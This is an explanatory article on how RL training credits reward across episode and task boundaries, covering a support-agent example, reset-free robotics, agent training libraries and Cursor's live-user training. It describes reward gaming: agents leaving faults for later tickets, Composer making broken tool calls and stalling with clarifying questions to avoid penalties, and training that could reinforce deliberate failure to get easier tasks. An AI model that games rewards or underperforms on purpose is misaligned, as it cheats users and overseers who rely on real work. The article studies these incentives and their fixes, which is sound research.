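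If each episode counts only its own reward, both choices earn 1, so training doesn't push the agent toward either. If the software adds the critic's value estimate for the next ticket, with a discount factor of 0.95, leaving the fault earns about 0.33 more. Leaving it raises the expected reward over the two tickets from 1.6 to 1.95, but lowers the expected number of repaired faults from 2.6 to 1.95. For the same reason, training would favour a temporary repair that soon fails in a way the agent knows how to fix.

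The problem arises because the reward counts successful tickets and the agent can influence which tickets arrive, so it can occur even if the critic's predictions are perfectly accurate. The developers could treat the end of each ticket as a true ending, but this would remove the incentive to make tidy fixes along with the incentive to leave faults behind. They could instead count every fault the agent repairs, or lower its score for known faults that it leaves in the account. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.33 for a known fault would remove the incentive to leave it.

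### Training without resets

Robotics researchers have studied environments without resets because resetting a real robot usually requires someone to put it and its objects back. In Sharma, Xu and colleagues' *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), training draws a start state once, and the robot then continues from wherever its actions have led. They suggest that a person could reasonably intervene on a real robot every few hours or days, or about every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, whereas simulated training typically resets every 100 to 1,000.

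Training without resets can have two goals. In the deployment setting, the robot practises without resets, but the developers care how well it later performs from a normal start state. A robot learning to close a door, for example, must also learn to open it so that it can practise again. In the continuing setting, the goal is the reward the robot collects along the way, as when it must keep a house clean.

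The support agent could have either goal, and the absence of a reset doesn't determine which. If the developers plan to use it for single tickets in fresh accounts, the lasting account is only a convenient place to practise, and crediting the agent for later tickets would train it for the wrong job. If it will stay in the same account for months, leaving later tickets out of its reward would be a mistake.

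Irreversible errors do more damage when a task queue never resets. A robot arm can push an object out of its own reach, and a support agent can delete records that every later ticket needs. Sharma and colleagues found that both standard algorithms and ones designed for training without resets often got stuck.

Credit can also cross a boundary when nothing carries over. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible. A fall led to a reset and, in the main comparison, a 10-point penalty. One version of the training counted reward after the reset, and the other did not. With SAC, an algorithm that uses a critic, the humanoid robot caused about 164 resets per 10,000 steps in the first version and about 1.4 in the second. It also earned more reward per step in the first (8.0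 against 6.2), even with the penalties for falls included.

The robot started afresh after every fall, so it gained nothing from the condition it left behind. Even so, if training stops counting reward at the reset, a fall loses all the reward that would have followed. But a fall loses little more than the 10 points if counting continues, which makes a faster, riskier gait worthwhile. Wan and colleagues found the same pattern in most, but not all, combinations of robot and algorithm.

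Adding nothing at the end therefore still affects the agent's incentives. If the support agent earned a little for every polite message, treating the end of a conversation as a true ending would give it a reason to keep the conversation going, while credit for later tickets would give it a reason to finish and move on.

### What agent software does at the boundary

Many current methods, including GRPO, have no critic, so they can't carry reward across a boundary in this way. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on how language-model training assigns credit, lists ArCHer and AgentPRM among the agent methods that have a critic. *Turn-PPO* (2025) trains its critic to estimate the reward from each turn onward.

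Some training methods have a critic but don't use it at the end of a rollout. Chen and colleagues set the value after the last collected step to zero in every rollout, so a rollout that reaches the turn limit (50 on household tasks, 15 on shopping tasks) is treated the same as one that finishes. Similarly, the standard advantage calculation in the training library verl works backwards from the end of the response, starting with a next value of zero.

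Some methods use the critic where a rollout stops early, but only within one task. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, trains a model on long mathematics problems. It pauses each response after 8,000 tokens, updates the model on the partial response, and continues the response in the next training step. At the pause, it sets the value of the next state equal to the critic's estimate for the current one. The critic trains only on finished responses, so its estimate covers the rest of the same answer and no other problem. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a simpler method, which gives a reward of 0 to any response that exceeds the length limit. Its developers also tried leaving these responses out of the advantage calculation, because the zeros could bias training against long answers.

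General reinforcement-learning libraries make the other choice easier. The PyTorch documentation for TorchRL describes an advantage calculation that adds the critic's value estimate when an episode is cut off. If a developer moved the support agent to such a library and marked the end of each ticket as a cut-off, actions on one ticket could receive credit for reward on later tickets without any change to the reward itself. This would require a critic that had learned to predict the reward from later tickets.

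It could also happen by accident. Some environments reset themselves as soon as an episode ends and return the first observation of the next episode where the training code expects the last observation of the old one. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, explains how to handle this in Gymnasium, a widely used interface for training environments. In one mode, the code has to fetch the true last observation from a separate place. In another, it has to leave out the false step between two episodes. If a developer forgot to do this and also ignored the signal that the episode had ended, the calculation would add the critic's value for the start of the next episode. Unlike in an environment that starts fresh each episode, that value would depend on how the agent had left the ticket queue.

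The boundary also depends on how developers group tasks into rollouts. In VETTA, credit passes freely from one turn to the next within a rollout. If the developers put ten tickets into one rollout, an action on the first ticket could earn credit for success on the tenth, even with zero added at the end of the rollout. Even if they called each ticket an episode, the incentivized episode would be all ten tickets.

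### Coding models that train on live users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its models on the reactions of people at work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The company serves the current version to users, turns their responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result for regressions. If the tests go well, it releases the new version. One cycle takes about five hours. AI Beat covered the report in March 2026 in *the agent learns to dodge*.

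Nobody resets a user's project between requests, so the agent's next task starts from code that includes any edits the user kept. The user's trust or irritation from the last exchange also carries over. Feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit, so the incentivized episode can extend past the end of the agent's answer. The report doesn't explain how Cursor divides reward when a user makes several requests in that time, so it's unclear whether an edit ever earns credit for the success of the next one.

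It also doesn't give the full reward. It reports that the training improved Composer 1.5 in comparisons between versions: the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues present both figures as measures of the result and don't say that either was part of the reward. A reward based on whether an edit survives would depend on later events than one based on the first reply.

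Cursor describes two unintended behaviours. At first, the system discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples could never bring a negative reward. Discarding an example doesn't reinforce anything by itself, but penalties for ordinary failures make the ordinary actions less likely, and that probability can shift to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by including the broken calls as negative examples.

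In the second case, part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if the developers hadn't noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

In both behaviours, the agent avoids a difficult edit now and leaves the work for another message. Avoiding an immediate penalty is enough to explain this, without any credit from a later session, so neither behaviour is evidence that live training teaches a model to plan across sessions.

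An earlier Cursor report, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives more detail on the crediting rule. It describes training the model that suggests a programmer's next change. In its simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the model should show it when p is above 25%.

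Each accepted suggestion changes the code from which the next one starts, but this rule ignores the effect on later suggestions. It discourages a suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance even if accepting it would make the next five much better, and encourages one with a 30% chance even if the likely rejection would make the user less receptive afterwards. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the possibility of showing more suggestions elsewhere in the code, so it may reach somewhat further than the example. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them 28% more often.

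An open-source imitation, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, counts a suggestion as accepted only if the user presses Tab within 10 seconds. If the user deletes the accepted suggestion a minute later, the reward stays the same.

Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Feedback would be less frequent but cover a complete outcome instead of a single edit. If Cursor rewards all the work since the user's last reply based on that feedback, the incentivized episode will grow from about an hour to several, and more of what the agent leaves in the project will affect its reward.

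### Choosing the next task by past success

Even if developers reset the account after every ticket, the queue can carry over the effects of earlier performance. Many training programs choose tasks based on the model's recent performance, to avoid those it always or never solves. According to a post on DEV Community, Cursor created harder tasks as Composer 2.5 improved, for instance by deleting features from working code for the model to rebuild. Because such a queue gets harder after success and easier after failure, a model could in principle raise its later scores by failing now.

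Rewarding an agent only for the current episode doesn't encourage it to fail deliberately to get an easier task next, because the failure gets no credit for the later task. Cooperating likewise got no credit for the next move in Krueger's game. GRPO's comparison between attempts at the same task doesn't change this.

A critic that carries reward from one task to the next can cause training to reinforce failure. Suppose each solved ticket earns a reward of 1, and the agent is certain to solve the current ticket if it tries but has a 90% chance on later tickets that are easy and a 30% chance on those that are hard. With a discount of 0.95, if failing makes only the next ticket easy instead of hard, the agent gains 0.57 in expected later reward, less than the 1 it gives up. If failing makes the next two tickets easy, the gain is 1.11, so training reinforces failing.

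How the sampler measures success matters as much as the critic. The sampler in this example reacts to a single result. If it instead used an average over thousands of rollouts, one failure would hardly change the next task, and the critic would have almost nothing to credit. Developers can also keep the sampler's choices out of the calculation by treating the end of each task as a true ending, even if they let reward pass between turns within a task.

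Choosing between models can also bring the incentive back. If developers compare checkpoints by their training scores, a checkpoint that fails more often gets easier tasks and may look as good as a stronger one. If the sampler kept every model near a 50% success rate, the scores would barely reflect ability. A fixed set of test tasks avoids this, because a checkpoint's earlier failures can't make the test easier.

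Even without such an incentive, a sampler can shape what the model learns. If the sampler drops tasks the model keeps failing, the model gets no more practice on them and may stay bad at them. For example, a support agent that fails at refunds early in training might see few refund tickets for the rest of the run, although no update rewarded it for avoiding them.
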